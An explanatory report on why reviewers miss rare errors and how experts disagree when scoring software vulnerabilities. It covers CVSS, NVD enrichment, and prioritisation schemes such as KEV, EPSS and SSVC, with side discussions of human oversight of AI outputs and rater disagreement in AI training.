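Reviewers might miss such items because they become worse at telling good from bad, or because they demand more evidence before calling something bad. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out, in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. People searching for rare targets became much more inclined to say that nothing was there, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably. Professionals were no less affected than novices.

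The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which often means that weak results went unpublished, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The shift was also larger when participants were told after every picture whether they had been right, feedback that reviewers in real jobs seldom get. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, some experiments find the opposite effect, in which people widen their idea of what counts as bad as bad items become rarer. Still, the radiologists in the clinic missed 30%, presumably while getting little immediate feedback.

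The problem may be worse for very rare items. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare objects may have been harder to recognize.

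It is less clear why reviewers miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, giving reviewers shorter shifts or more varied work will help more than asking them to be more suspicious. People catch some of their hasty mistakes if they can correct their last answer, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the overall tendency to miss rare targets as hard to reduce.

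Suppose a developer improves an AI model until 1% of its outputs are bad instead of 50%, and its reviewers miss bad outputs at the same rates as the radiologists. Out of 1,000 outputs, the number of bad ones falls from 500 to 10, and the number reviewers miss falls from 60 to 3. But each remaining bad output is two and a half times as likely to get through, which matters if a single one can do great harm. These experiments tested people looking at pictures, so the size of the effect for people reviewing code or research reports is a guess.

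### Advice from a machine

Overloaded teams often use software to decide where to look. This can cause automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. People may overlook a problem because the software did not flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found these errors among experts as well as novices. Training and instructions did not prevent them. People were most likely to stop checking an automated system when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do for a reviewer with a long queue.

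Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much wrong suggestions can mislead reviewers. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

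Warning people about AI's mistakes does not seem to be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025) studied 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They all diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

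NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) describes a project to bring AI agents into enrichment, so NIST may soon face this problem. An analyst who checks a product list drafted by software is in much the same position as Dratsch's radiologists. If the software only speeds up drafting and NIST keeps its second check on every record, the backlog will move to that check.

### Too many alerts

Automated tools can also wear reviewers out with warnings that don't matter, a problem known as alert fatigue. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers, where analysts watch an organization's systems for attacks, and interviewed 21. Most of the alarms that participants called false were technically correct: the software had detected what it was supposed to detect, but the cause was legitimate activity, which only a person who knew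 the organization could recognize. Making the software better at detecting the same events would not remove such alarms.

The study did not measure how many real attacks the analysts missed as a result. Medicine has better data on how people respond to repeated alerts. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about recommended care. For each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. Workload itself had no clear effect.

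The clinicians may have been right to ignore some of these reminders, since the researchers counted how often clinicians accepted reminders, not how often they made mistakes. But the result suggests that removing duplicates before they reach a reviewer may help more than reducing the reviewer's hours.

### Delays are visible, and missed errors are not

A manager can see a delay by counting the waiting records, and outsiders can do the same from the public records even when NIST's dashboard is wrong. A user who finds no product list in the NVD at least knows that it is missing.

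A mistake in a finished record leaves no such trace. If an analyst omits an affected version, the record has the same status as a correct one, and a scanner that relies on it won't flag that version. Finding the mistake takes a second check or an attack. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could routinely slip known cases into radiologists' work, which would measure *d* directly. Without a similar test, a team under pressure can shorten its queue and improve its figures by checking less carefully.

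A security practitioner told Computer Weekly that a flaw in BIG-IP, a line of networking products from F5, recently spent five months with a severity score of 8.7 because people thought it only let attackers knock a system offline. The score rose to 9.8 after the flaw turned out to let attackers run their own code, and by then they were already exploiting it. Companies that patched in order of severity had ranked the flaw too low in their queues for those five months.

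The practitioner was criticizing NIST's decision to stop routinely adding second scores. A second score might have exposed the mistake here. But NIST's analysts could easily have arrived at 8.7 as well, because they work only from public information, while a vendor may know more about its own product.

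## How well do experts agree on how serious a flaw is?

Every CVSS score, including the one for the BIG-IP flaw, depends on human judgments. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes version 3.1 as the most widely accepted version. In that version, the scorer judges a flaw on eight base metrics, choosing one answer for each. Most of the possible answers have a fixed weight.

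| Metric | What the scorer decides | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Where the attacker can strike from | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
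| User interaction (UI) | Whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the attack can harm things outside the vulnerable component's own security boundary | Unchanged or changed; no weight, but the formula differs |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information the attacker can read | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
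| Availability (A) | How badly the attacker can disrupt the service | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The eight answers together form the flaw's vector, which scorers write as a string such as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. There are 2,592 possible vectors. For a flaw with unchanged scope, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula as:

- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]
- exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
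- score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

A flaw with no impact scores 0. If the scope is changed, the impact formula is more complicated, low and high privileges get larger weights (0.68 and 0.50), and the sum is multiplied by 1.08.

Some flaws let anyone take full control of the affected program over a network, without logging in or needing help from a user. Such a flaw has an impact score of 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87, and an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. These add up to 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. But a second scorer might think the same attack works only under unusual conditions and requires an ordinary user account.

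| Attack complexity | Privileges required | Exploitability | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 3.89 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low | Low | 2.84 | 8.8 | High |
| High | None | 2.22 | 8.1 | High |
| High | Low | 1.62 | 7.5 | High |

Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high, so either change alone would move the flaw out of the critical category. A flaw with unchanged scope can score at most 9.8, so the React flaw got a 10.0 only because someone decided that its scope was changed.

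Scorers do disagree about these two metrics. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) lists a flaw that Zscaler, a cloud security company, scored as high complexity and low privileges. NIST's analyst scored it as low complexity and no privileges, having found no sign that an attack required special conditions or an account.

### Where the weights come from

The CVSS formula has no theory behind it. Experts at FIRST, which maintains CVSS, sorted a set of real flaws into severity levels and then looked for an equation that put each one in roughly the right range. Critics objected that nobody had justified the result, and one of them, Jonathan Spring, later helped to test it. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (2022), Mell, Spring and colleagues had 12 experts from the CVSS maintenance group compare the severity of 66 vectors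 that cover 90% of the flaws in the NVD. They combined the answers by vote and looked for scores that fit those answers while staying as close as possible to the formula's. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

The formula is therefore a fair summary of what its maintainers think. If two scorers give the same flaw very different scores, it is because they answered the eight questions differently.

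Version 4.0, available since November 2023 according to Red Hat's *FIRST announces CVSS v4.0 release*, changed some of those questions. *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the main changes. Attack complexity now covers only defenses that the attacker must get around, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must already hold on the target. Instead of rating scope, scorers rate confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems that the attack can reach. There are now 11 base metrics. Version 4.0 also replaced the scoring formula. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), experts compared examples from 270 groups of similar vectors, and their rankings determine the scores.

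### The Inspector General's test

The Commerce Department's Inspector General tested whether two qualified people would score a flaw the same way. Evaluators divided a random sample of 72 flaws among three cybersecurity specialists on staff, with two of them scoring each flaw under the version 3.1 rules. The specialists completed 69 flaws, and the two vectors matched for eight of these, or 12%. The evaluators also tried an AI model and found "a similar level of inconsistency", but did not name the model or give a figure.

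The 12% match rate is low partly because a match required the same answer on all eight metrics. If two scorers agree on each metric with probability *a*, and the metrics are independent, they agree on all eight with probability *a*⁸. Under that assumption, a 12% match rate corresponds to about 76% agreement on each metric.

The sample is also small, so the true match rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%, which corresponds to 70% to 82% agreement per metric. The per-metric figures may be slightly too high, because someone who misunderstands a flaw will probably get several metrics wrong at once.

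The Inspector General writes in the body of the report that severity scores were consistent 12% of the time, but the appendix shows that the test compared vectors. Different vectors can produce the same score, for instance if one scorer rates confidentiality high and integrity low and the other does the reverse. So the scores must have matched at least as often as the vectors, and the severity categories probably matched much more often.

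NIST replied that its analysts get several months of training and that "all scores are double-checked to ensure normalization". It drew the opposite lesson from the test, arguing that if scores depend so much on who assigns them, users need one trained team that applies the same method to every vendor's flaws.

That argument is reasonable, but NIST did not report how often two of its analysts agree when they work separately. Double-checking does not measure this, because a checker who sees the first score may simply accept it.

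Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) provide some outside evidence on NIST's consistency in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*. They looked for groups of flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, and found 159 among Microsoft's flaws. NIST's analysts gave different vectors to flaws within the same group in 62 of these groups (39%), and Microsoft did so in 75 (47%). Among Cisco's 41 groups, NIST's analysts varied in nine and Cisco in four. Some of these flaws really did differ, since vendors reuse standard descriptions, but the figures give little support to the idea that NIST's training removes most of the variation.

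### Larger comparisons

Zhang and colleagues also compared NIST's scores with those of the CNAs that issued the records. The scores differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored in the study's main dataset, which runs to January 2025. At most 39% of the vectors can have matched exactly, which works out at about 89% agreement per metric if the metrics are independent. That is better than the Inspector General's specialists managed, but some CNAs probably followed NIST's score when it was already available. The odds of a disagreement were about eight times higher when the CNA had published first than when NIST had.

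NIST has published metric-by-metric comparisons of its analysts' CVSS ratings with those of individual CNAs, and the rate of agreement varies widely. It was 73% for Zscaler, 53% for Artica (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Artica PFMS as of 09/17/2025*, 2025), and 93% for HiddenLayer, an AI security company (NVD, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025*, 2025). Each figure covers only about 30 flaws.

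*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of individual scorers. It surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and asked each to score four flaws, mostly of common types. Almost 60% chose "unchanged" for scope, and about 40% chose "changed". This split was nearly the same for all five flaws on which the study examined scope, although the official guidance calls for "changed" on two and "unchanged" on three, so the answers gave almost no information about the flaw. Two people picked at random would agree 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, and one participant likened asking ten people for their opinion to getting ten coin tosses.

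Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts had told them were troublesome, so their results are weak evidence about CVSS as a whole. In their study, years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people gave the official answer, although an earlier study by Allodi and colleagues had found that experience helped. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. The typical assessment took five minutes.

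*Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, found much higher agreement. Eight raters from universities and industry judged 25 threats by filling in the 11 metrics of CVSS 4.0 and ten additional factors. The researchers then derived severity categories from the answers, and these matched between pairs of raters 92% of the time.

Agreement was easier in this study because the raters practiced on two examples first and only had to choose the same broad category. The 92% also includes agreement by chance, which can be high if most threats fall into one or two categories. Still, the study suggests that people who disagree about the details can agree on roughly how serious a problem is, which is enough for many decisions about what to fix first.

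### When the scoring systems themselves disagree

Organizations often look at several kinds of score, and these agree with each other even less than people do. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) used four systems to rate 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS; SSVC; the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days; and the Exploitability Index, a research model that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history.

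Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, ranged from −0.01 to 0.03 between different systems. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four systems.

CVSS measures how much damage a flaw could do, EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, and SSVC recommends what to do about it. A flaw can be very dangerous without interesting any attacker, so disagreement between the systems is not evidence that anyone scored badly. Koscinski and colleagues' method also lowered kappa, because they divided most of the scales into ten equal bands and EPSS gives nearly every flaw a probability in the lowest one. Hellsten and colleagues applied four scoring systems to a model of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015, and also found strong disagreement. They recommend combining scores, whereas Koscinski and colleagues warn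 that averaging scores that measure different things may only add confusion. Some of Hellsten's coauthors work for Lockheed Martin, which makes one of the four systems.

### Why scorers disagree

Some disagreement is noise. Nine months after their survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to score two of the same flaws again from the same descriptions. 68% put at least one flaw in a different severity category. Across all 118 repeat ratings, 43% changed category, with 27 going up and 24 going down. Random variation should produce a roughly even split like this.

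Missing information is a larger problem for the NVD, whose analysts see only what is public. Zhang and colleagues discussed their results with NIST, six CNAs and seven other experts. They then classified 12 example flaws, of which five involved descriptions with too little detail and five involved facts that only some scorers had. NIST's analysts said they may have to assume the worst case when key information is missing. A vendor that knows an attack depends on rare timing will then give a lower score than NIST, even though both followed the rules.

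Experts can disagree about a flaw even when some of them have hands-on knowledge of it. Zhang and colleagues describe two analysts who had carried out an attack on runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. They rated the privileges required as high, because the attacker needs administrator rights inside the container. NIST, Red Hat and Canonical had rated them "none", and SUSE "low". The sources also disagreed about attack complexity. The five ratings included four different vectors, with scores from 7.5 to 8.6. All of these scores count as high severity, so a company that sorts flaws by category would have treated this one the same way whichever rating it used.

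Ambiguous definitions cause disagreements that more facts won't resolve. In a stored cross-site scripting attack, the attacker plants malicious code on a website, and it runs when someone visits the page. Official guidance counts that visit as "user interaction", but only 58% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey did. For a related attack in which the victim has to click a malicious link, 76% said user interaction was "required". People who answered "none" for the first attack understood the attack but interpreted the question differently.

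Finally, scorers may have an interest in the result. A researcher hoping for a bounty may want a flaw to look worse, and a vendor may want its product to look safer. NIST suspects this vendor bias but has not documented it.

Zhang and colleagues' data are the best available test of whether vendors understate the severity of their own flaws, and they don't clearly show that vendors do. The researchers write that vendors who disagree with NIST tend to score about 1.2 points higher, but that figure compares vendors with other CNAs, not with NIST. Together with the rest of the regression, it suggests that most kinds of CNA scored below NIST when they disagreed, and that vendors came closest to NIST, at perhaps a quarter of a point lower. NIST's analysts would produce the same pattern if they assumed the worst when information was missing, even if vendors were unbiased. The regression explains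 only about 12% of the variation, so individual vendors could still be scoring their flaws too low.

Some disagreement about severity doesn't need fixing, because the same flaw can be more dangerous in one product than in another. If one software distributor turns on a protection that another leaves off, the flaw is less dangerous in the first distributor's product, and a single score would be wrong for at least one of the two products.

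Better descriptions may already be improving agreement. Before 2025, more than a fifth of the descriptions that Zhang and colleagues examined had ten words or fewer, compared with 2.4% afterward. The share of CNAs that typically differed from NIST on at least one metric fell from 48% to 16%. But the researchers counted a flaw as an agreement whenever NIST had not scored it, and NIST began cutting back on second scores in June 2025, so part of the improvement may come from that cutback.

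### What disagreement does to AI training

Developers who train AI models on human preferences face similar disagreements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists agreement rates of 63% to 77% between raters, or between raters and researchers, in three projects from 2020 to 2022. Choosing at random between two answers would produce 50% agreement.

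If one answer is better and each rater independently picks it with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 63% therefore implies that *p* is about 76%, and agreement of 77% implies about 87%. At these rates, a reward model that always chose the better answer would match only about 76% to 87% of individual raters' choices. A developer whose reward model matches 80% of the labels can't tell from that number alone whether the model is near this limit or still makes many mistakes of its own. The same applies to an AI judge tested against single human verdicts.

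More labels help if the mistakes are random. Under the same assumptions, the majority view of three raters is right about 85% of the time when *p* is 76%, and 95% when it is 87%. A reward model can also average over thousands of examples from different raters, so it can be more accurate than any one rater.

Shared mistakes and ambiguous instructions don't average out. If 60% of raters read an instruction one way and 40% another, collecting more labels will only reproduce the split. A model trained on those labels will learn the more common reading, which will also score better in tests against labels from the same raters. For scope, a model could match almost 60% of the survey participants by always answering "unchanged", without learning anything about security.

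Zhang and colleagues rebuilt CVSS-BERT, a language model that other researchers had trained to predict the eight CVSS metrics from a flaw's description, and tested it on the scores of individual CNAs. For Wordfence, a company that catalogs flaws in WordPress plugins, accuracy on the user interaction metric fell by about 40%. Wordfence and NIST had scored that metric differently for 957 flaws. The model had learned one organization's way of scoring, and its accuracy depended on whose scores the researchers treated as correct.

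Disagreement between sources of CVSS scores can go unnoticed for years. Zhang and colleagues read 100 papers that mention CVSS, published at seven leading security and software engineering conferences between 2021 and 2025. They judged that this disagreement could substantially affect the results of 25 of them. Several of the 25 tested a new method against one organization's scores, treating those scores as correct.

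The practical lesson for AI oversight is to find out why raters disagree before buying more ratings. Asking some raters to judge the same outputs again after a few months would show how much of their disagreement is noise. Asking them to explain their choices would show whether they understood the question the same way. Asking raters which answer is "better" overall may also hide the problem that Koscinski and colleagues found, since one person may be rating accuracy and another usefulness.

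### When is a second score worth paying for?

The Inspector General's estimated saving of $800,000 over two years is roughly $12 for each record NIST would score a second time, if NIST keeps up its 2025 pace and about 80% of records arrive with a score. That is very little compared with the cost of a break-in, or even of an unnecessary emergency patch at one large company. But when the NVD is behind, the money matters less than the analyst's time, which could have gone to working on a product list.

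A second score is useful only if it can change what someone does. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, it hardly matters whether the score is 8.8 or 9.8, because users should patch it anyway. The score matters more when a flaw has no known attacks and is near the boundary between two severity categories that a company handles differently.

Two scores may still not be enough. Suppose two people independently decide whether a flaw is critical, and each is right 80% of the time whether or not it is. They will agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they will be right 94% of the time. In the other 32%, their answers don't show which of them is right, so someone has to assess those flaws a third time.

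This works only against random mistakes. If a vendor has published too little, a NIST analyst reading the same description is adding a guess, and it would be better to ask the vendor for the missing detail. If the definition is unclear, a rule from FIRST would settle thousands of cases at once. Independent scores are most justified where the original scorer has something to gain, so NIST's argument about vendors should be tested.

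NIST can carry out that test without scoring every flaw. *Collaborative Vulnerability Metadata Acceptance Process (CVMAP) for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs)* (Byers, Waltermire and Turner, 2020) describes a less laborious system that NIST had already designed. Analysts compare a CNA's recent records with their own work and place the CNA in one of three levels. For weakness types, for example, the NVD uses the last 40 records and sets the boundaries between levels at 70% and 95% agreement. NIST audits CNAs at the top level less often. Zscaler, Artica and HiddenLayer all had less than 95% agreement on their severity scores.

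This puts analysts' time where disagreement is most common, but it treats NIST's answer as the correct one. A vendor will lose marks when it is right because it knows its product better than NIST does, and will gain marks by copying NIST's habits. To measure accuracy, NIST would need a sample of flaws for which someone has established the facts, for example by carrying out the attack. The runC case shows that this takes real work and the result can contradict every published score.

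NIST's current rule, under which analysts step in if an existing score looks clearly wrong, takes even less work. It should catch typing errors and absurd scores, but probably not a dispute like the one in the worked example, where 9.8 and 7.5 both look reasonable to anyone who hasn't studied the attack.

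## Which findings should reviewers see first?

Attackers never use most published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in those months, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Google's count is smaller but rising faster. Greig reports that its researchers found 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

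So far, flaws discovered by AI tools have been about as likely to be exploited as others. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that 14 of them (1.3%) had been exploited, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. Many of these flaws are presumably recent, so the share may rise.

A team that picked flaws at random would therefore spend nearly all its time on ones that attackers ignore. Two measures show how much better a priority rule does:

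- coverage = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all exploited flaws
- efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all flaws that the rule selects

Statisticians call these recall and precision. A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that the rule selects. A random 10% of flaws would include about 10% of the exploited ones, so coverage divided by effort is how many times better than chance the rule performs.

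### Severity thresholds

A common rule is to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* tested this rule on about 239,000 scored flaws, using records of which ones attackers exploited in the following 30 days. The rule selected 50.7% of all the flaws, including 74.6% of the exploited ones (its coverage). Only about 6% of the flaws it selected were exploited (its efficiency), about one and a half times the share expected from picking flaws at random.

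Few organizations could keep up with fixing every flaw that scores 7.0 or more. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research at hundreds of companies, which on average could fix about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. If half of a company's flaws scored 7.0 or more, fixing them at that rate would take over three months, and new ones would arrive in the meantime.

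Raising the threshold shortens the list, but many of the remaining flaws have the same score. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) asked which flaws a team would choose if it could examine only 5% of new CVEs and took the highest CVSS scores first. The team could examine 1,919 of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. Only 241 scored above 9.8, so the other 1,678 would have to be chosen from 3,743 flaws tied at exactly 9.8.

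Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by putting the earliest published flaws first. For the first quarter of 2026, the list filled up partway through the flaws published on February 11. A flaw with a score of 9.8, published on March 11, missed the list only because of its date, and CISA later added it to its catalog of exploited flaws. A team that sorts by CVSS score will have some tie-breaking rule, even if it is only the order of the rows in a spreadsheet.

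### Flaws that attackers have already used

CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2021. According to Shimizu and Hashimoto's *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), a flaw is listed only if there is clear evidence that attackers are exploiting it. A published demonstration of an attack is not enough. There must also be clear guidance on how to repair the flaw, such as a vendor's patch, so a flaw that attackers are using may stay off the list if no fix is known.

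The catalog had 1,814 entries with repair deadlines in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* page. That is roughly half a percent of all published CVEs. CISA added 324 flaws between January 1 and November 27, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. Four fifths of the increase came after July, when CISA added 152 flaws, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025.

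If past exploitation is what counts, the efficiency of this rule is close to 100%, because a flaw must have been exploited to get on the list. Its coverage is much lower. Empirical Security's data show exploitation of around 12,000 different flaws every month. Even if attackers used every flaw in the KEV catalog each month, the catalog would cover only about 15% of them. The comparison is a little unfair to CISA, since sensors record a lot of activity that never amounts to a break-in.

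It is unclear how much a KEV listing speeds up repairs. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites a Verizon report which found that organizations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full repair was 43 days, which presumably covers only finished repairs, since most of the flaws were never fully repaired. These figures show that a listing does not guarantee a repair, but not how many organizations would have repaired the same flaws without it. Comparing listed with unlisted flaws would not answer that either, because an attack in the news gives people a reason to patch whether or not CISA lists the flaw. A better test would compare federal agencies, which have to meet CISA's deadlines, with companies that run the same software but don't have to meet them.

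Until June 2026 those deadlines came from Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, which gave agencies two weeks to fix most KEV flaws and six months to fix those with CVE numbers from before 2021. Agencies had to report on their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for being late.

NIST told its analysts to put KEV flaws first but set no deadline, and they took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 that the Inspector General checked. For agencies with two weeks to make a repair, a delay of a few days used up a good part of that time. A priority rule also needs a time limit, because without one nobody can tell when the team has broken it.

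### Predicting the next attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses machine learning to estimate each day how likely every published CVE is to be exploited in the next 30 days. Its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online discussion, published attack code and records of actual attacks.

When Empirical Security set EPSS version 4 to match the coverage of the CVSS rule, effort fell from 50.7% to 6% and efficiency rose from 6% to 47%. At that setting, EPSS was about 12 times better than chance. Empirical Security helps build EPSS and sells services based on it, so it has an interest in the result.

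EPSS version 5 came out on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scores 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. The announcement doesn't give coverage or efficiency figures for version 5, so the 2025 figures for version 4 are still the best available guide, though version 5 should do better.

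Those figures probably overstate EPSS's foresight. Attackers use many of the same flaws month after month, so a model given data on last month's attacks can predict this month's fairly easily. Predicting the first attack on a flaw is harder. Koscinski and colleagues checked 1,226 KEV entries against monthly EPSS scores from before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% had ever scored above 0.5, and 22.4% had no earlier score.

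The conclusion that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation relies on a threshold of 0.5, which is too demanding. If attackers use only one or two flaws in a hundred, a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation already belongs near the top of the list. A team with a fixed budget needs the exploited flaws to rank above the others. Some of the missing scores are also not a fault of EPSS, since a flaw that enters the KEV catalog on the day it is published cannot have an earlier score.

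### Deciding by consequences

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) turns the answers to a few questions directly into an action. In the version that CISA used before 2026, the questions covered the state of exploitation, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it gave them, and how much the affected system mattered to the organization's mission and the public's well-being. The answers determined whether a flaw was labeled "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act". "Act" meant repairing the flaw as soon as possible.

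On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the old directive with BOD 26-04, which turns a simplified SSVC tree into binding deadlines for federal agencies. The tree has four questions with two possible answers each. Is the flaw in the KEV catalog? Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network? Can attackers reliably automate every step up to and including exploitation? Does the attack give them total or only partial control of the software? The table combines the 16 possible outcomes from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

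| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |
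| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for break-ins |

The React flaw of December 2025 shows how this works. Attackers needed only one web request and no login, so they could automate the attack. The flaw also let them run their own code, which presumably counts as total control. On a public website, the deadline would have been three days from the start. When CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog two days after disclosure, the agency running the site would also have had to check whether anyone had already broken in. On an internal server, the deadline would have been 60 days at first and three days once CISA listed the flaw. Under the old directive, CISA first gave agencies 21 days from the listing, then cut that to seven.

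Three of the answers describe the flaw, and CISA publishes them for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its own machine is exposed. CISA treats a machine as exposed unless the agency can show otherwise, according to Automox, which sells patching software. That gives agencies a reason to find out what they own. An agency can also get a later deadline by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

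Tenable reports that in a trial at one large agency, only about 1% of cases had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The old directive had no category for flaws that could wait.

The simpler tree drops the question of how much a system matters. A public server that shows a cafeteria menu gets the same deadline as one that pays out benefits, if both run the same software. Keeping the question would take more of each agency's time and probably cause arguments, so CISA may have been right to drop it. There are no results yet. Agencies have 180 days from June 10, until about December 7, to start meeting the new deadlines, and FedRAMP (2026) has set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules.

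The shorter deadlines also make NIST's delays more serious. If CISA lists a flaw on a Friday, NIST can meet its one-business-day target on Monday, when a three-day deadline may already have arrived.

### Many small chances

A flaw with a 2% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days may never reach the top of an EPSS list. But if its score stays at 2% for a year, it has had about 12 chances to attract an attacker. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, proposed a metric that combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate whether attackers have already used it. In simplified form, with p₁, p₂ and so on as the scores in successive 30-day windows, it is:

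probability of past exploitation = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that attackers don't exploit the flaw in one window is 98%. If the windows are independent, the chance that they don't exploit it in any of the 12 is 0.98¹², or 78.5%, so the chance that they exploit it at least once is about 21.5%. Hellsten and colleagues used the same arithmetic to extend EPSS scores from 30 days to a year, because the 30-day probabilities for power substation equipment were too small to compare usefully.

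The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose EPSS gives 100 flaws a score of 2% each. Attackers use the same two every month and never use the other 98, but EPSS can't distinguish them. Its scores are correct in every window, yet after a year attackers have used only two flaws, not the 21 or 22 that the formula predicts. Real flaws are probably somewhere between these extremes, since attackers do keep returning to the same ones.

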